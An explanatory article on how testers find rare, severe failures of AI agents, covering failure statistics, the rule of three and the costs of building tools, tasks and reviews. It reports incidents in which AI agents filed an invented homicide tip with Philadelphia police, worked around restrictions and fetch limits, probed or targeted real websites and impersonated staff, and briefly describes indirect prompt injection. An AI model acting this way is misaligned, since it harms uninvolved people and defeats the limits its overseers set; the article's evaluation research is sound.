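# Finding rare, severe failures of AI agents: what manual testing costs and what automation changes

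## Agents, tools and the failures that matter most

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task step by step. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The tools turn some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or moving money. Companies test agents before releasing them and quickly find the common failures. Very rare failures that do great damage are much harder to find. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2023, and much of their work concerns the resources this search requires.

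### An agent that pays invoices

A small company might hand its incoming invoices to an agent that can search, read and send email, look people up in a contact list, and make bank transfers. Each of these is a tool, a function the agent can call. The transfer tool, for instance, takes an account number and an amount, and returns a confirmation or an error message. The tools and the data and state they read and change make up the environment. In this example, the data and state are the mailbox, the contact list with the suppliers' bank details, and the company's account with its balance and payment history.

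A situation is one request and one starting state of the environment. An example is the request "Pay this week's invoices" with three unpaid invoices in the mailbox and $40,000 in the account. If the bookkeeper has already paid one of the three by hand, the same request makes a different, harder situation.

A run is one attempt by the agent at one situation. For example, the agent might search the mailbox and get back three messages. It opens the first, an invoice for $4,200 from a printing firm, looks up the firm in the contact list, finds an account number and calls the transfer tool. The bank returns a confirmation. The agent emails the firm to say the money is on its way and opens the second message. After every call, the tool's reply is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The full record of calls and replies is the transcript of the run.

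*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard notation for this loop. At time *t*, the environment is in a state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a*, which moves the environment into a new state. A run is a sequence of observations and actions. The notation is useful because it separates *s* from *o*. An agent making a bank transfer sees only what the transfer tool returns, not the bank's ledger. If the bank executes the transfer but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees an error message and may pay twice by trying again.

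### Why acting is different from writing

Much of the earlier safety work on language models dealt with harmful text, such as abuse or dangerous instructions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 test suites for agent safety and gave several reasons why agents need separate treatment. The first is that actions may be irreversible. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't recall an email or a transfer that the agent has already sent. Some actions are easier to reverse than others. An honest supplier will refund a duplicate payment, and a bank can sometimes recover a transfer within hours, but a fraudster who has emptied the receiving account won't return the money.

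Errors also compound over the steps of a run. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a single error can affect the rest of the run. For example, if the agent opens the wrong one of two contacts with similar names, it can carry out every later step correctly and still send the money to the wrong firm. Qi and colleagues make the more general point that a minor early error can cascade into actions with large consequences.

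An agent also changes its environment as it works, and those changes affect what happens next. If one payment drains the account, the next will bounce. The bank may then send an automatic email, which the agent will also read. A tester who looks at one exchange at a time, as one might with a chatbot, will miss failures that exist only in the sequence.

An attacker can put instructions to the agent inside something it will read, such as an invoice. This technique is known as indirect prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let an attacker use a specially written email to make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

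Most of the trouble an invoice agent can cause doesn't require an attacker, though. Li and colleagues describe a class of failures in which the goal is harmless but the agent causes harm while carrying it out. They say the most common kind is giving a tool a wrong argument, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer. They also describe a failure that occurs in long runs. A model can hold only so much text at once, so many agents summarise the earlier part of a long run, and the summary can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". An invoice agent with that defect would behave well in a short test but might start paying without approval on a busy day, when the run is long.

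### Severity, frequency and two ways of being rare

The severity of a failure is how much damage it does, including how hard the damage is to undo. Its frequency is the share of tasks in real use in which it happens. A frequent failure is not necessarily severe. The invoice agent might open one email in fifty with "Dear Sir or Madam" when it has the supplier's name, and nobody would delay a release over that. Sending $90,000 to a stranger once in 100,000 tasks would be a reason to delay, but a test of a few hundred runs will almost certainly not show it.

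The long tail is the many kinds of failure that are each rare but together matter. If the invoice agent could misdirect a payment in 1,000 distinct ways, each occurring once in a million tasks, then at 10,000 tasks a month any given one would occur about once in eight years. Together they would misdirect ten payments a month. Fixing last week's failure would barely reduce that total, because next week's will be of another kind.

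A failure can be rare because the situation is unusual or because the agent makes an unusual choice in an ordinary situation, and the two kinds require different searches. An unusual situation might be one where a supplier really has changed banks, the real notice is in an email thread with a forged one, and the invoice is due today. Unusual choices can occur in ordinary situations because language models normally produce text by a weighted random draw among possible continuations, so the same agent in the same situation can act differently from one run to the next. It might pay a routine invoice correctly thousands of times and swap two digits of the account number once.

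Written out, the frequency of a failure is a sum over situations:

frequency = Σ (how often the situation occurs × how often the agent fails in it)

Suppose the forged-notice situation comes up in one task in 10,000 and the agent falls for the forgery half the time. Suppose also that half of all tasks are plain invoices and that the agent garbles the account number in one in 10,000 of them. Each failure then occurs in one task in 20,000, but they are hard to find for different reasons. Somebody has to think of the forged notice and build it, after which two or three runs will probably expose the failure. Testing for the garbled account number takes no imagination, but it takes about 10,000 runs or more before the tester can expect to see the failure.

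Many real failures mix the two. For example, an agent can lose an important instruction when its run is long, which is somewhat unusual, and a summary happens to leave the instruction out.

### The four jobs of a test

To test the invoice agent in even one situation, somebody has to do four things.

1. Provide the tools. The agent needs a mailbox, a contact list and a bank that respond when it calls them, and the bank had better not be the company's real one.
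2. Set up the situation. Someone writes the invoices, fills in the contacts and the payment history, and makes sure they fit together. If the forged notice refers to an order that appears nowhere else in the mailbox, the test has become a different and easier one.
3. Think of the risky case. Somebody has to have had the idea of a genuine notice and a forged one in the same thread.
4. Judge the run. Someone reads the transcript and decides whether the agent failed.

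It is often easy to judge a run in which the agent pays the wrong account, but harder when the outcome is fine and the conduct is not. If the agent pays the right account without checking which of the two notices was genuine, the company loses nothing, but the agent's behavior is still alarming. For this reason, Qi and colleagues argue that evaluation should cover the course of a run as well as its result. An agent may also do everything a careful bookkeeper would do and still pay a fraudster, because nothing it could have looked up would have revealed the fraud. The tester has to decide whether that is a failure of the agent before counting failures.

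In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues argued in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* that finding an agent's risks is laborious because people must build the tools, set up each situation by hand and search for the risky cases. They predicted that as agents and their tools grow more complex, the labor of testing will make rare, severe failures increasingly difficult to find. To address this, they built ToolEmu, in which a language model writes the tools' replies.

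Agents with more tools are harder to test because they can combine them in many more ways. An agent with three tools can make 243 different sequences of five calls, if it may repeat a tool. An agent with thirty tools can make about 24 million. Nearly all of those sequences are pointless, so the count overstates the work, but a person or a program still has to pick out the few that are dangerous.

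### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The four jobs do not always fail together. On July 18, 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The agent filled in the tip form and submitted it.

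Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the agent's tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The agent went on to claim that it remembered someone nearby who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening an account, buying anything, typing in personal details or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently thought about what an agent might do wrong on a strange website, but did not list giving a witness statement about a murder.

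The harm was small, largely by luck. Police checked their records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the spam filter had let it through, a detective might have spent days on it. A team that grades severity only by the damage that followed would rank this run near the bottom, which seems wrong because the agent's conduct would have been the same either way.

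Novaknown, a minor outlet, reports in *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the run. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the company told the police on October 7, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In this test, the live web provided the tools, and random selection set up the situation and accidentally produced the risky case. Those steps cost almost nothing, but the result wasn't judged until ten weeks later, even though the evidence was already in the logs.

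A single run also can't show whether a failure is rare because the situation is unusual or because the agent seldom fails in it. Agents rarely land on a page with a homicide tip form, and Claude Haiku 4.5 might file a false tip there nearly every time, or it might leave the form alone in 99 runs out of 100. Only repeated runs on a copy of the page could distinguish these cases. The difference affects the remedy, because an agent that nearly always files the tip has a gap in its instructions or training that a developer can target directly.

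Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other incidents from its tests and its internal use of Claude. The report sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
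- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and considers them significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip fits that description poorly, because no restriction blocked the agent on the police page; it invented a task and completed it. The failures in this one report therefore do not all have the same cause, and training agents to stop sooner when they meet a restriction may do little to prevent failures like the false tip.

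Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects the police and others whose websites have forms. It also means that, while the ban lasts, testers can't use live websites as realistic test settings and have to build their own homicide tip form to see what Claude does with one.

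## How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

To learn how often an agent fails, testers run it many times and count the failures. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs to measure, so the rarest failures require a very large number of runs.

### The chance of seeing one failure

Call the frequency of a failure p. If a tester draws a task at random from real use and the agent attempts it once, the run contains the failure with chance p and is free of it with chance 1 − p. Suppose the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. Then the chance that n runs are all free of the failure is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one run contains the failure, so

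chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that happens once in 100 tasks has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs. In general, a 95% chance takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, where p is the probability of failure on each run. This is close to 3/p when p is small, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299,572 runs for a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

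The result of a small test for rare failures depends partly on luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for stored robot skills in which each skill gets 100 attempts and fails if even one ends in a safety abort, such as the arm leaving its workspace. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes the safety part of this exam 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% passes 13% of the time. A skill can also fail through bad luck. The researchers reran four of the failed skills on 300 new layouts and concluded that the exam had been right about two and that a third had probably failed by bad luck. The fourth was too close to call.

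### What a clean record proves

Suppose the invoice agent completes n runs without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, that rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

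After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month could pass all 1,000 tests and still misdirect 30 payments each month.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Drug-safety guidance applies it to side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be anywhere below it.

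A clean record also means little if nobody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. A tester would have counted the run in which Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police as clean for 72 days. If a judge misses half of all failures, the tester needs about twice as many runs to see one.

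A clean test record, meaning one with no failures, is weaker evidence of safety when the failures in question are rarer. Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate, using 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean record shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the odds shift by less than 1%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety test suites are close to worthless, since they are adequate for common failures, though orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. For rare failures, a single observed failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record, so testers have good reason to search for one.

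### Building the situation on purpose

Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's mailbox and writes from the supplier's real address, asking for payment to a new account. This happens in one of every 2,000 tasks the invoice agent handles. The agent usually holds the payment and asks the bookkeeper, but one time in 50 it pays the thief. The failure rate is therefore 1/2,000 × 1/50, or one in 100,000 tasks.

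A tester who draws tasks at random needs about 300,000 runs, equal to two and a half years of the company's invoices, for a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once. If the tester instead writes the thief's email and puts it in the mailbox, the failure rate is 1 in 50, and the tester needs 149 runs by the same formula.

Constructing the situation directly cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 2,000, because the situation arises in only about one task in 2,000. The agent is no more likely to pay the thief in the test than it would be in the same situation in real use, but the tester no longer spends runs on tasks in which this failure can't happen. The rarer the situation, the more runs this saves. For the agent that garbles account numbers on plain invoices, which are half of all tasks, testing only those invoices cuts the work from about 60,000 runs to about 30,000, and choosing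 situations more carefully won't cut it much further.

Random runs have the advantage of covering failures nobody has thought of. If the agent completes 300,000 random runs without failing, its combined rate of all failures is probably below 1 in 100,000. If it completes 149 runs with the thief's email without failing, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 2%, but the tester has learned nothing about other situations.

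Even so, random testing is slow to uncover a long tail of rare failures. Each of the 1,000 ways of misdirecting a payment occurs once in a million tasks, so together they occur once in 1,000. About 3,000 random runs will probably reveal that the agent misdirects payments, but they will show only about three of the ways. Seeing a particular one would take about three million runs.

A built situation must also be one that a good agent would handle correctly. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a testing procedure produces a failure 90% of the time in a dangerous model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single attempt that finds nothing is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure from an ordinary test set aimed at a 1-in-1,000 failure. If the procedure also produces a failure 90% of the time in the acceptable model, its result doesn't help the tester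 tell which model they have. The thief's email would be equally uninformative if it were so convincing, and the company's records so thin, that a careful bookkeeper would pay too.

### Weighing failures by their cost

Suppose that in a million tasks, the agent makes ten payments to the thief, each losing $50,000, for a total of $500,000. It also makes ten thousand small errors, such as rounding a currency conversion badly, that cost $1 each, or $10,000 in total. The payments to the thief are a thousand times rarer than the small errors but cost fifty times as much overall.

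Random testing would make the $1 errors look like the main problem. In 1,000 runs, a tester would expect to see about ten of them and would have a 1% chance of seeing a payment to the thief. A team that fixed every error it saw would probably be fixing errors that account for only 2% of the loss.

A company can estimate its expected loss by multiplying the frequency of each kind of failure by its cost and adding up the results. This requires an estimate of the frequency, but the rule of three gives only an upper bound. After 1,000 clean runs, that bound is 3,000 failures in a million tasks. At $50,000 each, those failures would cost $150 million, but this figure is not an estimate of what the company should expect to lose. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations, and recommends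 using everything already known about the risk instead.

Severity also affects how much evidence a team should demand before release. In Kaur's version of this idea, the team compares how bad it would be to release an unsafe system with how bad it would be to delay a safe one needlessly. If the first is a hundred times worse, and the team initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should wait until clean runs have shifted the odds a hundredfold toward safe. That takes 915 clean runs if an unsafe system fails 1 time in 100 and a safe one half as often, but 921,028 if the unsafe system fails only 1 time in 100,000 and the safe one again half as often.

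Multiplying by cost leaves out harms with no agreed price, such as a leaked medical record, a death, or a detective's time spent on an invented witness. It also doesn't account for who bears the loss, which may be someone other than the company doing the calculation, or for when losses happen. A small firm might survive ten losses of $50,000 over the eight years that a million tasks take, but not ten in one week. A team can avoid some of these problems by setting a separate limit for each grade of harm, though it still has to decide how low each limit should be.

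### The same arithmetic for self-driving cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula, with miles in place of runs, to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. They did this separately for deaths, injuries and crashes. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

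Less severe harms take less testing because they are more common. Making the same argument for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, takes 3.9 million miles, or two months. For reported crashes, it takes 1.6 million miles.

Those figures assume a perfect record. If the cars sometimes kill people, as human drivers do, measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would also need other methods, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

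*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Cars are built with precautions that give engineers some confidence before any test drive, so it argues for measuring how much the miles add to that confidence. The writer concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. The objection applies to agents too. If the bank refuses any transfer to an account the bookkeeper hasn't approved, that gives the company a better reason to trust its invoice agent than 1,000 clean runs could.

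The industry did turn to simulation. In February, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Its latest simulator can produce a tornado, an elephant in the road or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, which are almost impossible to record in quantity on real streets. As with the thief's email, the developer builds the situation instead of waiting for it. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman accepts that simulation is essential but says even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard.

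By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance in the RAND calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence, but it comes from a service already open to the public, and RAND asked what developers could show before launch.

### When runs are not independent

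The formula holds only if each run is drawn independently from the deployment distribution, which is the set of situations the agent will meet in real use and how often each occurs. Testers often break this condition by rerunning the same few situations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, who also forecast rare failures from smaller tests, give each query its own failure probability. For n queries, the chance of at least one failure is then

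1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. The earlier calculation still holds if every run uses a freshly drawn task, because then only the average probability matters, but it can be far off when the tester reuses tasks. Suppose the tester of the invoice agent draws 150 tasks at random and runs each 2,000 times. According to the earlier calculation, these 300,000 runs should give a 95% chance of catching the payment to the thief. But the chance that the thief's email is among the 150 tasks is only about 7%. If it isn't, no number of runs on those tasks can reveal the failure.

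Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. Testers often write one situation and then vary the names and amounts, and results within such a family of tests tend to agree. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ measures how strongly its results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 runs count as about 294 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper limit from the rule of three then rises from 3,000 failures in a million tasks to about 10,000.

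Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't put any of these counts directly into the formula. The same caution applies when a tester adjusts each attempt based on the last. Kaur would count a hundred such attempts as one trial, because a tester who starts with the wrong approach may keep using it for all hundred.

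Attempts in real use may depend on each other as well. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage and let it try a few times. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has less than a 1% chance of finishing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can be that confident for only up to 10 attempts.

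## What testing by hand costs

Putting the thief's email into the invoice agent's mailbox on purpose cuts the testing from about 300,000 runs to 149. But somebody has to write the email, and there has to be a mailbox to put it in. A team pays for a tool once. It pays for design and setup again with every new situation, and for computing and judging with every run:

total cost = tools + situations × (design + setup) + runs × (computing + judging)

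The prices in this sum differ so much that two teams with equal budgets can end up with very different tests.

### Tools

Most published prices for imitation tools come from AI training. AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. Startups sell environments for agents to practice in. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000. Barber and Denain repeat that figure in a 2026 newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people in the trade. One interviewee said a good copy of a complex product, such as the chat program Slack, costs around $300,000.

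These prices are a fair guide to the cost of testing because a training environment has the same parts as a test: tools, a starting state, a request, and a way to grade the result. AI companies also use the same environments for both, although one startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for testing by 10 or 20 to one. However, sellers spend many rounds fixing the grading because a model in training will exploit any weakness in it, and a test might not need that work. A safety test also needs a trap with a fair way around it, which an ordinary training task doesn't.

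A hastily built copy of a website can create more work than it saves. A researcher told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let an AI write it and check little of the result. If a copy of a bank's website still shows the old balance after a transfer, the agent may reasonably send the money again, and the tester will record a failure that the real site would not have caused.

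A good copy, however, can be reused for years. Barber and Denain report that one imitation of an office program might support hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites and that buyers keep them for later models. Simulating a whole workplace costs more. *SpecOps* (2026) reports that *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software firm with its own websites, code, chat and colleagues, took over 3,000 hours to design. At $100 an hour, that would cost over $300,000.

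### Testing on real systems

A team can avoid building tools for a test by letting the agent use real ones, as Anthropic did in the test where the agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. This saves the team work but may cause problems for other people.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could hack, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

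AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its testing only at the end of September, after several teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design tests. Internet access led to weeks of staff work and a long delay, although it had seemed to have no drawbacks.

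A test can affect people who have no connection to it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in a safety test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents didn't reach any private data.

A simulation doesn't remove this risk if the agent can get out of it. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security company Irregular, describes a hacking test in which Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company. The name matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulated network, but in a handful the agent targeted the real domain. Irregular usually checks its invented names against real companies, but it missed this match because the domain was obscure. Estimates of the work needed to build a simulated tool should therefore include sealing it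 off.

### Situations

Once the tools exist, someone has to design each situation and fill in the data. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and said $20,000 was possible but rare.

Researchers who counted their hours arrived at similar figures. The 130 long web-research tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) took at least 1,000 hours of human labor to create, or nearly eight hours each. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) estimate 9 to 18 hours of expert work for each of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject and makes a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. At $100 an hour, the labor for the two projects would cost between $770 and $1,800 a task. Neither team had to build tools, since their agents use the live web and, in the second project, Google's ordinary office programs.

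Much of this time goes into checking that each task is sound and can be graded. For *Mind2Web 2*, one group proposed tasks, another refined them, and at least two experts had to validate each one. Every task has its own grading script. The scripts average 50 checks and scores each, and the largest has 603. Gill and colleagues had an AI model draft their grading scripts, but the drafts always contained mistakes or missed steps, so a person had to debug each one against a finished example that a human had made.

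A safety test has further requirements. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 risky tasks for agents that write and run software. In some, the agent installs a package that secretly sends passwords to an outsider. To avoid measuring luck or laziness, a task must meet three conditions: the agent can't finish the job without meeting the trap, it can spot the trap with reasonable care, and the safe way of working takes no more effort than the harmful one.

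Feng and colleagues also built a harmless version of every risky task, so each idea required two working situations. The harmless version shows whether an agent avoided the harm through care or incompetence, since an agent that can't install packages at all will never install a malicious one. The team found that building took much more work than designing, so it discarded weak written plans before building anything.

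Cheap labor can't easily replace experts in building these tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose a harmful way of doing a task when a harmless one is available. Building its cases required people who understood each field of risk, and then working tools for both the harmless and the harmful options. The paper describes crowdsourcing such cases as impractical.

Even experts tend to build test situations that are too tidy. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks and picked the files an agent would need for each, between 7 and 11 per task. In half of the tasks, the employee whose job the agent was doing had access to 775 files, so the experts had kept about 1% of them.

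Agents read the evidence they needed 90.4% of the time when they had only the files the experts selected, and 72.8% of the time when they had everything the employee could see. When they found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. An invoice mailbox with three messages has the same defect as the experts' selections, because it can't show whether the agent would overlook the genuine bank notice among hundreds of other emails.

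Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task also changed the agents' pass rate, by 6.6 percentage points on average. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company, but they suggest that the results of a hand-built test depend partly on the taste of the person who built it.

### Runs

Computing is usually the cheapest part of manual testing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for five sets of tasks and three leading models. One pass over 500 software-repair tasks cost $715 to $935, or under $2 a run, and the most expensive combination of task set and model cost about $12.50 a run. Hua and Lian paid about $26 a run, including automated grading, for agents that had to read long company documents.

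Reading the transcript takes more time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to go through 289 transcripts of agents working in teams, creating a collection called MP-Bench. Each expert decided whether each step had contributed to the failure and, if so, wrote down why and what the agent should have done. A transcript averaging 33 steps took each expert about 31 minutes, and one averaging 8 steps took about 14. The whole job took 346 hours.

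At $100 an hour, 31 minutes costs about $52, more than 25 times the $2 of computing. The two averages fit a rule of about nine minutes per transcript plus 40 seconds per step, so a run of 121 steps would take an hour and a half to read. A tester who only wants to know whether money went to the wrong account can finish much sooner by looking at the payments, but would then count a run as a success even if the agent paid the right account without checking the notice.

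A second and third opinion multiply the bill. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, needed reliable examples of computer work done correctly and incorrectly, so that they could test AI judges on them. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying them out. The middle-length example had 121 steps. The company that employed the annotators reported these hours for 850 recordings:

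| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions and recording the work | 4.00 | 3,400.0 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445.0 |
| Review of the type of mistake | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 | 1,020.0 |
| All stages | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

The original estimate was 1,960 hours, but the work took three times that because of extra rounds of review, and checking took up 44% of the total. Lù and colleagues still did not use 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of correct work, because reviewers had raised doubts that nobody could settle. A safety team can expect similar overruns, because it too will discover halfway through that its reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure.

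### Many runs, few situations

Suppose a new situation costs $500 to design and set up, each run costs $2, and having a person read the transcript costs $50. The first run then costs $552. Running the situation again costs $52 if a person reads the transcript, or $2 if code can determine the result, for example by checking which accounts received money. For the price of one new situation, a team can run an old one about ten more times with a person reading each transcript, or 276 more times with code checking the results.

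A team with money left over will therefore be tempted to spend it on reruns, which can produce many runs of few tasks. Feng and colleagues recorded 86,496 runs, which code judged without human readers, but these cover only 212 risky tasks and their 212 twins. They ran each task four times with each of 51 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools.

That design works well for its purpose, comparing agents, but it is much weaker as a search for rare failures in any one of them. If a failure happens one time in 50 in a given situation, four attempts have only about an 8% chance of showing it. Repeating the 212 situations more often would not reveal failures that occur only in other situations.

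Teams can get more tests from the same budget by making variants of existing tasks. For example, Gill and colleagues changed the topic of a presentation task from the history of video games to gene editing, while keeping many of the steps. The new topic requires different web searches and a different slide deck, so this is a reasonable way to test research skills. A safety team that varies the names and amounts on a forged invoice learns less from each variant, since results on near-copies tend to agree.

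Making runs cheaper doesn't help much either. Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict from the early steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, and to stop the run once the prediction is certain enough. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26%, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. Stopping early would save an invoice company some of its $2 per run, but it could also hide the failures the company is looking for, since an agent that handles nine steps of a payment correctly may still send the money to the wrong account on the tenth.

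### Failures nobody thinks to build

Price limits the variety of tests, and so does what testers can imagine. They get many of their ideas from failures somebody has already noticed. Feng and colleagues took their risk categories from problems users had reported with two coding agents and from the safety policy of one of them, and adapted many of their tasks from user reports and catalogues of known software flaws. Hua and Lian's experts wrote tasks about real events at the company. Tests based on real events are realistic and can catch an agent repeating a known mistake in a new place, but they are unlikely to produce a kind of failure that has never happened.

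Failures that need several conditions at once are especially hard to think of. Suppose the invoice agent handles a forged bank notice correctly unless the supplier has also just changed its name, the bookkeeper is on holiday, and the run is so long that a summary has dropped the instruction to confirm new accounts. Only when all three are true does it pay the thief. None of these conditions is unusual, and a tester might well try each of them, but the agent would pass every test that tried only one.

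Testing every combination of unusual conditions is expensive. If a tester lists 20 conditions, there are 190 ways to combine two of them, 1,140 ways to combine three and 4,845 ways to combine four. Building every combination of four at $500 each would cost $2.4 million. A suite of 200 situations with four conditions in each can include every pair, since each situation contains six pairs, but it can't include every combination of three and covers 4% of the combinations of four.

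A tester could cover more conditions by packing ten into each situation, but the details would have to fit together, and if the agent failed, the tester would have to work out which conditions mattered. A mailbox full of strange coincidences may also look like a test, which may make the agent behave more carefully. Feng and colleagues' rules instead require builders to keep only what the task and its trap need and to remove anything that reveals the test.

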